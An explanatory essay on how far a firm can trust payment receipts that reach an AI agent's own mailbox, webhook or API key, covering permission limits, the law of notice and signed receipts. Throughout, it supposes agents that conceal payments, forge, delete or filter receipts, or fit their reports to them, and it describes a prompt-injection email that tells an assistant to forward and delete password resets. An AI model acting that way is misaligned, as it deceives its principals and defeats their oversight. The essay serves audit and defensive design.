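# Receipts That Reach an AI Agent's Own Inbox, Webhook or API Key

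## What a receipt proves, and what changes when the agent can handle it

An AI agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for someone by acting on other systems. It might send email, book rooms, call online services or pay bills. The other party normally replies with a confirmation, such as an order number from a shop, a notice of transfer from a bank or a reference from a booking site. These messages have always served as evidence too, because the person whose conduct is in question did not write them. If a clerk claims to have paid the electricity bill, a receipt from the electricity company gives the employer something to go on besides the clerk's word.

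That works only if the clerk could not have written the receipt or thrown away an awkward one. This condition can easily fail with AI agents, because the confirmation may go to an address or account that the agent runs. In June, Nylas (2026), which sells email infrastructure to software developers, brought out of beta a mailbox and calendar that an AI agent "owns end to end". A supplier that emails a receipt to such a mailbox is sending it to the agent whose conduct it documents.

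The *principal* is the person or organisation for whom the agent acts and who needs to know what it did. The *operator* runs the agent's software and infrastructure; sometimes this is the principal, but often it is another company. The *counterparty* is the outside party that the agent deals with, such as a shop, a bank, a supplier or an online service. A *receipt* is a message in which the counterparty states that an action happened, and on what terms. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), a proposal for receipts that online services would sign, distinguishes almost the same parties under other names. It separates the operator from the principal with good reason, because an operator whose interests differ from the principal's can rewrite the agent's records before the principal sees them. The operator can also generally do anything to a mailbox that the agent can.

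The *receipt channel* is the route a receipt travels and the place where it ends up. In an *agent-controlled channel*, the agent can read, delete, filter or fabricate messages. In a *principal-controlled channel*, only the principal holds the credentials and settings. Many real channels fall between the two, with the agent holding only one or two of those four powers, so it helps to consider each power separately.

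### Three reported payments and a possible fourth

Suppose a small firm authorises its agent to pay three supplier invoices in September, and at the end of the month the agent reports three payments. The report may be accurate, or it may leave out a fourth payment. The agent might have paid one supplier twice after a connection timed out, or paid a stranger because of an instruction hidden in an email.

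The firm needs different evidence to establish whether the three reported payments took place and whether there were any others. Auditors call the first question *occurrence*, meaning that every recorded action happened, and the second *completeness*, meaning that every action that happened is in the record. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, takes the distinction from an international auditing standard, ISA 315, and applies it to agents' logs. One of his cases, with records constructed for teaching, closely resembles the firm's problem. An agent's log lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway, which other people run, lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao leaves the question open until another record shows who sent the email.

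A single receipt is evidence that a payment occurred. If the firm gets a genuine receipt from a supplier for 1,200 euros, the supplier very likely received that amount. The receipt doesn't show that the firm owed the money or that anyone had approved the payment.

One receipt can't show that the firm has a complete record of payments. For that, the firm has to reason from all the receipts it received. If three came and no fourth did, probably nobody made a fourth payment. This inference holds only if payments reliably produce receipts and the receipts reliably reach the firm. Figuera makes the same distinction for a public log of receipts. If the log holds twenty matching entries and its operator returns only ten, each of the ten passes every check, and the owner can't tell from them that ten are missing.

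### Inbox, webhook, API query

Email is the most familiar route, and Nylas' *How Agent Account mailboxes work* describes how a message reaches an agent's mailbox. The sender's mail server looks up which machine handles mail for the agent's domain and delivers the message there. Nylas then applies any rules attached to the account, which can reject the message, mark it as spam or put it in a particular folder. It stores whatever gets through, normally in the inbox, and notifies any subscribed programs. Finally, it adds the message to a conversation thread, which the agent can fetch before deciding how to respond. Because the rules run before storage, a receipt that a rule rejects never enters the mailbox, and nobody can later recover it from the trash.

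A *webhook* is an automatic message that a service sends to a registered web address when an event occurs. Stripe, a payments company, describes the usual arrangement. The customer registers an address (an "endpoint"), and Stripe sends structured data to it when, for instance, a bank confirms a payment. The data goes to a program rather than to a mailbox that a person can read, and the program may store the data, act on it or drop it. If the agent runs that program, the firm's copy of the receipt is whatever the agent recorded.

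Delivery can also fail without anyone misbehaving. According to Stripe's *Manage webhook endpoints*, Stripe retries undelivered events for up to three days when an endpoint is down, so a receipt may arrive late or never. At Strike, another payment service, an endpoint can opt out of retries by answering with one of two standard error codes, according to its *Failure recovery* page. An agent that controls the endpoint could use this to discard a notice and prevent any retry.

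On the third route, the counterparty keeps the record in its own systems and sends it only on request. The agent requests it through an API, the interface programs use to query a service, with a secret key that identifies the account. Stripe's *List all events* documents such a request, which the caller can limit to a range of dates or a maximum number of results. Because the agent chooses what to request, the answer it passes on can be accurate but incomplete. For example, if it asks for payments between 1 and 20 September, the answer will omit a payment made on the 24th.

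The one great advantage of this route for the principal is that the counterparty's own record stays intact even if the agent drops a notice or narrows a query. Strike keeps 30 days of events for each account, including events for which the customer had no active webhook subscription. The firm could request these events itself, if it holds a key and asks in time. If it waits until 5 October to check September, the first days of the month will already be gone.

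### What the agent can do to its receipts

Vendors tend to give API keys broad access by default. According to *Permissions*, the documentation of AgentMail, another company that provides mailboxes for agents, a new key has full access within its scope (an organisation, a group of inboxes or a single inbox), apart from a few rights that someone must grant explicitly. A developer can instead limit the key to a list of chosen permissions, with separate ones for reading messages, deleting messages, editing sender lists and changing webhooks. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* makes the same distinction for payments. Any person, agent or system with an account's secret key can do anything in the account, including trigger payouts, while a restricted key has read, write or no access to each type of resource. It is unclear how often developers use these restrictions for an agent that pays invoices,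 and the defaults do not encourage it.

A receipt is weaker proof that a transaction occurred if the agent can fabricate it. In Gmail, a program with the right credential can put a message straight into a mailbox without anyone having sent it. Google's reference page for the operation, *Method*, compares it to a standard email command that adds a message to a mailbox, and notes that it bypasses most scanning and classification. Any one of three permissions allows this, including `gmail.modify`, which Google's list of permissions describes as the right to read, compose and send email, without mentioning insertion. A firm that grants `gmail.modify` to an invoice agent may not realise that the agent can also plant a fake receipt from a supplier.

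Forging a receipt is harder in other mailboxes. Nylas' *Supported endpoints* lists no operation for inserting a received message, and Nylas does not let an agent's account send under someone else's address. An agent that runs its own webhook endpoint can forge a receipt by adding a line to a file. And if the principal sees only what the agent passes along, the agent can make up the receipt in its report without touching the mailbox.

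A fabricated receipt can also replace a real one. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies the records that agent software keeps of its own runs and distinguishes three faults in them: omission, rewriting and fabrication. Rewriting a receipt amounts to deleting the genuine message and putting an edited one in its place. If the agent paid 2,100 euros on an invoice for 1,200, the rewritten receipt could show 1,200, and the firm would still have the right number of receipts.

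*Deleting* receipts weakens proof that the record is complete. Gmail's broadest permission lets a program delete mail permanently without first moving it to the trash. Google advises developers to request this permission only if they need to delete mail that way. In a Nylas mailbox, an ordinary delete moves the message to the trash and triggers a notice that the message has changed. That notice could alert the firm if it goes to someone other than the agent.

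*Filtering* has the same effect as deletion and is easier to overlook, since the agent can set up a filter before there is anything to hide. Gmail has a separate permission for creating and editing filters. Nylas has rules that block, archive or trash incoming mail, and it keeps an audit record of the rules that ran, which again helps only if somebody checks it.

Even an agent with narrow rights can keep some of this power. Google's *MCP Reference* lists the tools that Google offers to AI applications for working with Gmail. They can search, read, draft and label email, but they can't permanently delete or insert messages. However, the labels that the documentation names for use with these tools include TRASH and SPAM, and a label on a thread also applies to future messages in that thread. An agent limited to these tools probably couldn't destroy a receipt, but it might still put one where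 nobody would come across it.

*Withholding* means keeping a genuine receipt from the principal by deleting it, filtering it or not forwarding it. Zhao gives a short proof that the remaining receipts can't show whether one was withheld, however closely the firm examines them. In one possible history of September, the agent made three payments, and in another it made four and removed the fourth receipt. The firm finds the same three receipts in both, so any rule based only on those receipts must return the same verdict. "There was no fourth payment" would be wrong in the second history, and "there was a fourth payment" would be wrong in the first, so a rule that never errs can answer only that the question is undecidable.

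His model assumes that the agent may omit its own actions but never records one it did not take, and that it cannot alter what an independent party writes. Both assumptions fail in an inbox that the agent controls. Zhao observes that trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. A receipt in such an inbox was written by an independent party, but the agent keeps it and could change it.

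If the firm does find a receipt for a fourth payment in the agent's inbox, that receipt keeps most of its value as evidence. The agent could have deleted it, would have had every reason to if it was hiding something, and had few motives to plant it. The agent's access to the inbox therefore weakens reassuring receipts much more than receipts that count against the agent.

Records can end up incomplete without anyone intending it. Dai and colleagues compared the logs of SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, with a separate record kept outside it. When the model sent several requests at once, or a request with an argument that the program rejected, the program refused the reply and saved neither the reply nor the refusal. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model. Every entry in the logs was true, and the logs looked orderly. A mailbox rule written in good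 faith to clear out automated mail could leave similar gaps in a firm's receipts.

*Reading* looks harmless, since it leaves every receipt in place. Its effect is on the agent's report. An agent that cannot see the receipts has to commit itself before it knows what evidence the principal will have, and a false report runs the risk of a contradiction. An agent that reads them first can fit the report to them. If a receipt for the fourth payment has arrived, it mentions the payment and calls it a duplicate that the supplier will refund. If by some accident none has arrived, it keeps quiet. Either way the report and the receipts agree. A year without one mismatch would be impressive from an agent that never saw its receipts. From an agent that read them before it wrote each report, it would be much weaker evidence of honesty. (Reading also lets a well-meaning agent notice that a payment failed,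 which is the main argument for allowing it.)

### How much belief should move

Some invented numbers make the loss easier to see. Suppose a genuine payment produces a receipt with probability 0.98, and the other 2% go missing. Suppose also that a false claim of payment coincides with a matching receipt by accident, such as a supplier's clerical error, with probability 0.001, and that before seeing any receipt the firm gives a claimed payment a 0.9 chance of being real.

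Bayes' rule says how a receipt should change that 0.9. It is simplest with odds. The firm starts at 9 to 1 in favour. It then multiplies by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the receipt is if the payment happened than if it did not:

0.98 / 0.001 = 980

One receipt raises the odds to 9 × 980 = 8,820 to 1, a probability of about 0.9999.

Now let the agent be one that would fabricate a receipt for half of its false claims. The top of the fraction stays where it was. The bottom becomes 0.5 for the forgeries plus a sliver for the accidents in the other half, 0.5005 in all:

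0.98 / 0.5005 ≈ 1.96

The odds go from 9 to 1 to about 17.6 to 1, a probability of about 0.946. The receipt is the same as before, but the firm's remaining doubt has gone from about one in 8,800 to about one in 19. If the firm could treat the three reported payments as independent, the chance that all of them are genuine would be 0.9997 in the first case and about 0.85 in the second. It probably should not, since an agent that forges one receipt is more likely to forge the next.

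The same reasoning applies to a missing receipt. Suppose the firm starts with a 2% suspicion of a hidden fourth payment and finds no fourth receipt. With an untouched channel, a real fourth payment would leave no receipt only 2% of the time. If there was no fourth payment, the absence of a receipt is almost certain (stray receipts are too rare to visibly change the result). The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.02, the odds of a fourth payment drop from 1 to 49 to 1 to 2,450, and the suspicion falls to about 0.04%. If the agent would delete half of such receipts, a real fourth payment leaves no receipt with probability 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51, and the suspicion falls only to about 1%. If the agent would delete all of them, the firm would find no receipt whether or not there was a fourth payment, so the suspicion stays at 2%.

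| How often the agent would tamper, given something to hide | Belief in a claimed payment after a receipt (starting at 0.9) | Suspicion of a fourth payment after no receipt (starting at 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.9999 | 0.04% |
| 1% of the time | 0.9988 | 0.06% |
| 10% of the time | 0.989 | 0.24% |
| Half the time | 0.946 | 1.0% |
| Always | 0.898 | 2.0% |

Tampering means fabricating receipts in the middle column and deleting them in the last. In the bottom entry of the middle column, every false claim comes with a receipt but 2% of true claims do not, so a receipt slightly lowers the firm's belief.

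In the second row, a 1% rate of fabrication multiplies the chance that a claim backed by a receipt is false by about eleven, from 0.011% to 0.124%. A 1% rate of deletion raises the suspicion of a hidden payment by only about half. Genuine receipts already go missing 2% of the time, so a few deletions add little to the number already missing. Matching receipts almost never turn up by accident, so even a little forgery produces far more false matches than accidents do. On these numbers, once the fabrication rate is well above one in a thousand, the likelihood ratio is roughly one divided by that rate. The strength of a receipt then depends far more on how often the agent fabricates receipts than on the supplier's bookkeeping, and improving the bookkeeping cannot raise the ratio.

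The firm should also be careful if a receipt is missing for one of the three payments that the agent did report. In an untouched channel, a missing receipt lowers belief that the payment was made from 0.9 to about 0.15. That is a large drop, but it doesn't prove that the agent lied, so the firm should ask the supplier.

All of this is easy to calculate from the tampering rates, but in practice those rates are unknown. They apply only when an agent has made a false claim, which may be rare. If an agent makes a false claim about one payment in a thousand, three thousand payments give it about three occasions to forge a receipt, too few to distinguish a 1% tampering rate from a 50% one. A long clean history with an agent is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Experiments can create such occasions on purpose, but their results are specific to the models and settings tested.

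### Honest agents and forwarded receipts

Even if an agent will never forge or delete anything, the firm cannot use the top row of the table unless it knows this. Suppose the agent is perfectly honest, but the firm allows a 1% chance that it is the sort of agent that would back every false claim with a forgery. For a single receipt, the arithmetic is then that of the second row, and the likelihood ratio falls from 980 to about 89, though no forgery has taken place or ever will. What the firm can learn from a receipt therefore depends on what it has reason to believe about the agent. This is somewhat circular, since the firm wanted receipts because it was unsure of the agent but can take them at full value only if it is already sure.

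Dai and colleagues use the word "hearsay" for a record backed only by its writer's word, after the legal rule that a party's statements about its own conduct do not prove that conduct. A receipt that the agent forwards differs somewhat, because a supplier may really have written it. But the firm may be unable to tell a forwarded message from an invented one unless the message carries something the agent could not have produced, such as a cryptographic signature, and the firm checks it.

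*Hearsay* suggests that even a careful reader may not be able to tell the difference, though its experiments used the logs of coding agents, not supplier receipts. Three language models read the logs, said what had happened, and marked which of the passages they cited had support from something other than the agent's own words. They overestimated that share by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points. The standard was lenient, because it counted a tool's output as support even when the agent's own software had filed it, much as an agent might forward a receipt. Human readers also missed most of the alterations in a separate test. When the researchers carefully altered logs in one place each, a panel judged 37% of the altered copies to be altered, along with 10% of the untouched ones. A receipt for an invoice is shorter and more regular than a coding log, so a forger has fewer details to get right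 and a reader has fewer chances to catch a mistake.

Forwarded receipts are still useful for catching honest mistakes, which the calculation lumps together with lies. An agent may honestly believe that a payment went through when the bank rejected it. If it has to produce the receipt, it will look for one, fail to find it, and correct itself or at least leave the receipt visibly missing. For such errors, a forwarded receipt is nearly as good as one sent straight from the supplier. If nine false claims in ten are honest mistakes and the tenth is a lie backed by a forged receipt, the third row of the table applies, at 0.989, which may be adequate for a stationery bill. The receipt adds almost nothing against an agent that is willing to support a lie with a forged document.

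## The case for letting the agent receive its own receipts

An agent that books a hotel room for a conference may have to open an account on the hotel's website, click a link in a verification email, pay, and keep the booking reference. A week later, the hotel may write that it has moved the guest to another building. Some of these messages are evidence of what the agent did, and the agent needs all of them to do its job. If they go only to the firm's accounts department, the agent has to stop at the verification step until someone sends it the link.

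In *You Don't Need to Receive Email Anymore*, Singh describes the alternative of having an agent receive email for him. He helps build AgentMail's email infrastructure, so he is hardly neutral. He tells a coding agent to create a new mailbox and subscribe to a newsletter with its address. The agent fills in the form, opens the verification email and clicks the link. The newsletter then goes to the agent, which tells him if anything in it matters, and the originals stay in the mailbox in case he wants them. He admits that he has barely tested bookings, where a mistake would do more harm than a missed newsletter. Nylas (2026) offers developers similar recipes for signing an agent up to an outside service and extracting one-time codes from its inbox.

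People also delegate chores largely so that they can stop reading the mail that chores produce. The technology writer Siegler (2026), in *Blame My AI Agent*, has agents from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic watch his inbox and tell him what needs a reply. At first he didn't trust them and checked the inbox himself as well, but a few months later he was content to leave it to them. He still turns down the replies they draft, because he wants to know what goes out in his name. Anyone worried about receipts would rather he kept reading the mail and delegated the replies, but many people would probably make the same choice he did.

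A receipt is no use as evidence if nobody opens it, which favours sending receipts to an agent that reads them all. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten payments in a thousand go wrong, nine through honest error and one that the agent would conceal. An agent that reads every receipt could catch the nine honest errors but would not report the tenth payment. An owner who opens one receipt in ten would catch, on average, 0.9 honest errors and 0.1 concealed payments. The agent would therefore catch 8.1 more honest errors, and the owner would do better only if a concealed payment cost the firm more than 81 times as much as an honest error.

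That can happen. Sending 5,000 euros to a stranger loses 250 times as much as paying a 20-euro stationery bill twice. It's unclear how often owners open such messages once the alerts pile up, but the firm doesn't have to choose one reader. The numbers are a good reason to let the agent see its receipts, but not to make it the only reader.

### How an agent-owned mailbox works

A developer can create a Nylas mailbox from the command line, on a web dashboard or with a single API request, according to Nylas (2026). The API request specifies the address and can set a password that lets a person open the mailbox in an ordinary mail program. With AgentMail, the agent can request a mailbox itself, without a person at a console, according to Perera's *Can an AI agent have its own email address?*, an article on the company's blog. If the agent crashes and repeats the request with the same identifier,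 it gets its old mailbox back instead of a second one.

Nylas puts each new mailbox in a *workspace*, a group of mailboxes that share a policy and rules. The policy limits things like storage, and the rules sort or refuse mail. By default, the limits are the highest the billing plan allows, and every message goes to the inbox.

Nylas's inbound rules can match only the sender's full address, domain or domain ending, so they treat receipts and advertisements from the same address alike. Nylas applies the rules before the agent sees the mail, so the agent may report in good faith that no confirmation came when a rule had blocked it. If a temporary error prevents Nylas from checking a blocking rule, Nylas asks the sending server to try again later, which should delay a receipt without losing it.

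Nylas then stores the message. Many suppliers send the receipt as a PDF attachment. If the attachment is larger than the policy allows or of the wrong type, Nylas drops it and delivers the rest of the message, so the agent may get a covering note without the receipt.

When a receipt arrives, a webhook wakes the agent. If the message text is longer than about a megabyte, Nylas leaves it out of the notice and the agent's program has to fetch it. AgentMail keeps a queue of notices that agents can collect if they run only now and then. It doesn't send notices for spam, blocked mail or mail that failed authentication unless the developer asks for them. By default, then, a receipt mistakenly marked as spam stays in the mailbox but doesn't wake the agent.

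Nylas deletes the message after the number of days set in the policy. Nylas' *Agent-Owned Mailbox Lifecycle Management* gives 30 days for free accounts and 365 for its full platform. A firm with a free account checking the quarter's receipts on 31 December would find those from December but almost none from October or November.

### The agent's mailbox or the principal's

The firm could instead give the agent access to a mailbox that its staff already use. *Agentic Email* (2026), an essay on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, explains that this is dangerous because a working mailbox is full of sensitive information, anyone can send messages to it, and the agent can write to the outside world. Simon Willison, another developer, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", because an attacker can send a message that tricks the agent into sending secrets out. In his example, an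 attacker emails the assistant to say that its owner wants his password-reset emails forwarded to a new address and then deleted from his inbox. An agent that complied would withhold evidence from its principal without any dishonest aim of its own.

A separate mailbox holds only the mail from the agent's errands, so a mistake there does less damage. Summer Yue, an AI researcher, lost messages when an agent deleted them from her inbox. A separate mailbox still carries some risk because it receives the password resets for every account the agent has opened.

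A separate mailbox also makes it clearer who did what. Perera points out that when an agent works in a person's mailbox, everything it does looks as if that person did it. If a receipt disappears from a shared accounts inbox, the firm may not be able to tell whether the agent or the bookkeeper deleted it. If the receipt disappeared from the agent's own mailbox, the firm would suspect only the agent and its operator.

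However, the firm's staff open the accounts inbox every day, so they may notice a strange receipt before the agent gets to it, or remember it after it has gone. Usually only the agent opens its own mailbox. The separate mailbox gives the firm privacy and clearer responsibility, but staff are less likely to see a strange receipt. Nylas' optional password lets people check the agent's mailbox too, but this only helps if somebody uses it. MailSlurp, another email service for developers, instead gives the agent a view of a connected Gmail mailbox, with only the rights that the developer grants.

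### Limiting the agent's rights

A moderate version of this view lets the agent keep the receipts but removes some of its rights over them. The four most obvious limits differ considerably in how much they protect the evidence.

The firm can let the agent read receipts without letting it delete them. In AgentMail, withholding the right to delete messages also protects whole conversations from deletion. The firm should also withhold the separate right to change labels, or the agent could still hide a receipt by relabelling it. For a principal's Gmail or Microsoft mailbox, Nylas lists a read-only permission as sufficient for fetching messages. In Gmail, that permission also stops the agent from planting a fake receipt.

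Denying the agent the right to set filter or forwarding rules stops it from diverting receipts before they arrive, but it can still delete them afterwards. In AgentMail, the developer does this by withholding the rights to edit sender lists and webhooks. Nylas needs more care because its rules and policies belong to the developer's whole application, and in its published examples the same kind of API key sends messages, creates rules and sets policies. A developer who gives the agent that key to send email also gives it control of the filters. A Nylas recipe shows a safer design, which routes all of an agent's sending through one function in the operator's own code. If the key stays in that code, the agent never holds it. The operator then controls the filters, so a principal who uses another company's agent has to trust that company.

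An agent that can edit the retention policy can get rid of receipts without deleting them itself. It can shorten the storage period to a few days and let the provider's routine clean-up remove them. Fixing the period so that the agent can't change it prevents this, but doesn't stop the agent from deleting receipts directly.

Under a drafts-only limit, the agent writes messages and a person sends them. AgentMail has separate rights for creating drafts and sending them, and MailSlurp saves a draft until a separate request sends it. This limit protects the firm's reputation much more than its receipts, because the agent can still read, delete and filter incoming mail. But unless a person approves the message, the agent can't email a supplier to ask it to reissue a receipt with a different amount or send future receipts to another address.

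Limiting the agent to writing drafts also has more drawbacks than the other limits. Siegler finds it tedious to review what his agents have written, and a firm that reviews every message has to go back to reading email. *Agentic Email* describes a stricter arrangement, in which the agent can only read mail, has no internet connection, and leaves its proposed replies in a text file for a person. The essay concedes that such an agent can do far less. For example, it couldn't click a verification link, which is the main reason for it to have a mailbox.

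| Limit | Power it removes | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Read without delete | Deleting messages | Read; filter, if it can edit rules or labels; invent receipts in its report |
| No filter or forwarding rules | Diverting future messages | Read; delete what has arrived; invent receipts in its report |
| No change to retention | Deleting by shortening the storage period | Read; delete single messages; filter; invent receipts in its report |
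| Drafts only | None directly | Read; delete; filter; invent receipts in its report |

When a firm adopts the first three limits and the agent can't insert messages into the mailbox, the receipts are nearly as good as untouched ones. If the firm finds no receipt for a fourth payment, it again has good reason to think the payment never happened. This gives the firm most of what it wanted, and the agent can still click the links in its mail.

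The firm gets this benefit only if it opens the mailbox itself, because the limits don't ensure that the agent's own summary is accurate. Someone at the firm therefore needs a separate login. AgentMail's documentation gives an example of a read-only key, which would suit a bookkeeper.

The limits also apply to only one mailbox, but the agent usually tells each supplier where to send the confirmation. If it can create mailboxes, it can give a supplier an address the firm doesn't know about. AgentMail lets a developer restrict a key to a single mailbox, and such a key cannot create others, whatever its permissions. An agent with a web browser might still sign up for an address elsewhere. The firm can therefore be fairly sure that it has every receipt sent to the mailbox, but less sure that no receipts went to another address.

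Under all of the limits, the agent can still read its receipts, which is the point of the arrangement, so an agent that reads them before reporting can fit its report to them. The firm can reduce this problem by having the agent register each payment before making it, when no receipt exists yet. The firm can then check the receipts in the mailbox against what the agent registered.

### When an unread message counts as received

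A notice sent to the agent's mailbox can also bind the firm even if nobody there has read it. Suppose a contract lets a supplier change its prices by giving notice. The supplier emails the agent that a standing order will cost 8% more from 1 November unless the firm cancels by 20 October. The agent files the message without telling anyone. After 20 October, it is probably too late for the firm to cancel.

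Section 15 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that US states enact with their own changes, treats an electronic message as received once it enters a system that the recipient has designated or uses for messages of that kind, unless the parties agree otherwise. The recipient must be able to retrieve the message, and the system must be able to process it. Nobody has to read it; in the version Massachusetts enacted, a record is received "even if no individual is aware of its receipt".

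A firm that puts the agent's address on its orders has very likely designated that address, so the mailbox rules have legal consequences that whoever set them may not expect. If a rule refuses the supplier's message, it probably never enters the system, but if a rule accepts the message and moves it to the trash, it probably counts as received, although no one will ever see it. A firm whose operator holds the only password might argue that it could not retrieve the message, but a court may have little sympathy because the firm chose that arrangement.

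States differ on the details. The Hawaii State Legislature added a subsection under which a record has not been received unless the intended recipient receives it, which gives a firm there more grounds to argue that it did not receive a record. Under the Hawaii text, an automatic acknowledgement from the recipient's system establishes that a record arrived, but not that its contents match what the sender sent. An agent that automatically confirms every email may therefore establish that a record arrived when its principal would want to dispute it.

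The law of agency also leads to a similar result. Under sections 5.02 to 5.04 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US common law, notice to an agent who has authority to receive it counts as notice to the principal. The principal is also treated as knowing what the agent knows, if it is material to the agent's duties. *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement* (Loewenstein, 2013) describes the main exception, which covers knowledge the agent acquired while acting entirely against the principal's interests.

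The exception would seldom help the firm. The Ninth Circuit's *4.13 Adverse Interest Exception*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, calls it narrow and quotes a ruling that the agent must "completely abandon the principal's interests". An agent that ordered useful supplies for months and hid one awkward email has not done that. Even if an agent is wholly disloyal, its principal can be liable to someone who dealt with it in good faith and had no reason for suspicion, provided the agent acted within its authority. The instruction concerns an agent's acts, but section 5.04 gives good-faith outsiders much the same protection when the issue is knowledge. A supplier that emailed a price change to the address on the order form would normally qualify for that protection.

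All of this assumes that the software is an agent in the legal sense, and it probably isn't. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as requiring one "person" to agree that another "person" will act for it. Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook on agency that a computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also think applying agency law directly to AI agents is a mistake. They would use that law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent.

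The firm gains little if its software is not an agent. The rules about an agent's knowledge would not apply, but neither would the exception for disloyal agents. The mailbox would still be a system that the firm uses, and section 15 requires nothing more. If a separate company operates the software, that company is a legal person and could be the firm's agent, so notice to the company might also count as notice to the firm.

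The legal objection is weaker than it seems, because the same rules apply to a message that sits unread in the firm's own accounts inbox. An agent that checks its mail every few minutes may well notice the price rise sooner than a bookkeeper who checks only on Fridays. Section 15 also lets the parties agree otherwise, so the firm can require in its contracts that price changes, cancellations and other formal notices go to an address that a person reads, and leave verification links and order numbers to the agent.

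## The case for signed receipts, whatever channel carries them

Limiting an agent's mailbox rights protects a receipt only while it is in that mailbox, and only if the firm sets the limits correctly and reads the receipt there itself. A supplier can protect the receipt directly by signing it with a digital key that the agent never holds. Even if the agent receives the receipt in its own inbox and forwards it a month later, the firm can still check that the supplier wrote it and that nobody has changed it.

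Signed receipts help a great deal against forgery. A signed receipt raises the firm's belief in a claimed payment from 0.9 to about 0.9999 no matter how trustworthy the agent is, so the firm can trust the receipt without first trusting the agent. But a signature doesn't stop the agent from throwing a receipt away, so it does little to reveal a hidden fourth payment.

### Signatures and shared secrets

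To sign receipts, the supplier's software generates a linked pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one. The software uses the receipt and the private key to calculate a short string, the signature. Anyone with the receipt, the signature and the public key can confirm that the signer held the private key and that the text is unchanged. If the agent changes 2,100 euros to 1,200, the check fails.

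The firm must get the right public key, though. An agent could generate its own key pair, sign a fake receipt in the supplier's name and enclose its own public key, and the check would succeed. Farley's (2026) *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, a draft format for recording what an agent was allowed to do, forbids verifiers to rely on a key that arrives inside the receipt unless an independent source confirms it. Farley calls a signature checked against an unconfirmed key "strictly worse than no signature at all", because it gives false assurance. The firm could take the key from the supplier's website or save a copy when it signs the contract, but it shouldn't have the agent fetch it.

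An agent can also misuse a genuine receipt. It could present August's receipt for 1,200 euros as September's, or use one receipt for two invoices. The supplier can prevent this by including the invoice number, the date and the payer in the text it signs. The supplier should be careful with anything it copies from the agent's order, such as a note field, because its signature would then cover the agent's own words.

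Many webhooks use a *shared secret* instead of a key pair. The sender computes a tag from the secret and the message, usually with a method called HMAC, and the receiver repeats the calculation to check that the tags match. Shopify's order webhooks carry such a tag. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposal for authorising agents' requests from a separate machine, uses these tags because they are fast to compute. The paper acknowledges that the gateway checking the tags could also produce them, so the record proves nothing to an outsider who distrusts the gateway's operator.

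An agent that runs a webhook endpoint is in the same position as that gateway. It needs the secret to check incoming messages, and it can use the same secret to forge a receipt, with a valid tag, for a payment that never happened. The firm therefore can't rely on the tag to rule out forgery by the agent, although the tag does protect the agent from strangers. If the firm keeps the secret from the agent and checks the tags itself, the agent can carry receipts but can't forge them. But the firm could then forge them, which would weaken them as evidence in a dispute with the supplier.

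Some commerce systems already offer public-key signatures. Google's *Order lifecycle (post-purchase)* covers the order updates that shops send Google under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shared standard for online orders. In the January 2026 version, a shop could use either a secret shared by Google or its own key pair. In the April version, Google tells the shop to sign with its private key and name the matching key in its public profile. Adobe's *Webhooks signature verification* describes a key pair for Adobe's shop software, but the feature is off until an administrator enables it. In any of these systems, if a program checks the signature on arrival but stores only the order details, the firm can't verify the signature again later.

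### DKIM signatures on ordinary email

Suppliers may already sign their emailed receipts without having planned to, because much ordinary email carries a DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) signature. The sending server signs the message body, including any attachments, and some of the header lines, which must include the "From" line. The domain's owner publishes the public key for checking the signature in the domain name system, the directory that computers use to look up internet addresses. An agent that plants a fake message in a Gmail inbox cannot give it a valid signature from the supplier's domain.

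A valid DKIM signature shows that a server with the domain's key signed that text. It doesn't show whether the text is true or who wrote it, and it doesn't always identify the supplier. If the supplier bills through an online invoicing service, the signature may belong to the service, and an agent could open its own account there under the supplier's name and send itself a properly signed receipt. The signature also doesn't cover the address mail servers deliver the message to, so a genuine receipt can pass the check in a mailbox it wasn't meant for.

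The firm needs the original message, because a summary or printed copy has no signature to check. Mail providers usually record the result of their own check in a header, but an agent that can insert messages can also write that header, so the firm should repeat the check. It should do so soon after the message arrives or save the public key, because domains replace their keys and the old one may be gone when an auditor looks for it a year later. It should also confirm that the signature covers the whole body, because DKIM lets a sender sign only the first part, and anyone can then add text at the end without invalidating the signature.

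Despite these gaps, DKIM is probably the easiest improvement for a firm whose agent forwards receipts by email. It makes planting a fake receipt much harder, and the supplier doesn't have to adopt anything new.

### Sello, from the agent's request to the owner's search

Figuera designed a protocol called Sello for the services that an agent calls, such as a payment service or a calendar. The firm first creates a pair of encryption keys. The public key goes into the agent's *authorization token*, a digital pass that the agent shows to each service. The issuer signs the whole token, so it becomes invalid if the agent substitutes another key. Figuera found no earlier system that ties an encryption key to a token in this way.

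When the agent makes a request, the service checks the pass, then carries out or refuses the request. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the outcome, the time, and a *hash* of what the agent sent and received. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The service encrypts the receipt to the firm's key, signs the encrypted package with its own key, and submits it to a public log named in the pass.

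The log is append-only. Its software combines all the entries into a single summary hash, which independent witnesses countersign, so the operator can't alter or remove an entry without the change showing.

To find its receipts, the firm hashes the token and searches the logs it trusts for entries containing that hash. It then confirms that each entry is in the log, looks up the service's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the receipt. The agent handles none of this, so it cannot forge or intercept a receipt. Sello therefore protects receipts by routing them around the agent as well as by signing them.

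A standard Sello receipt contains the hash of the payment instruction but not the amount. A firm checking invoices could hash the instruction it had authorised, in exactly the same format, and compare the two hashes. A mismatch would show that the agent had sent a different instruction, but not what was in it, unless the service had put the amount in an optional field.

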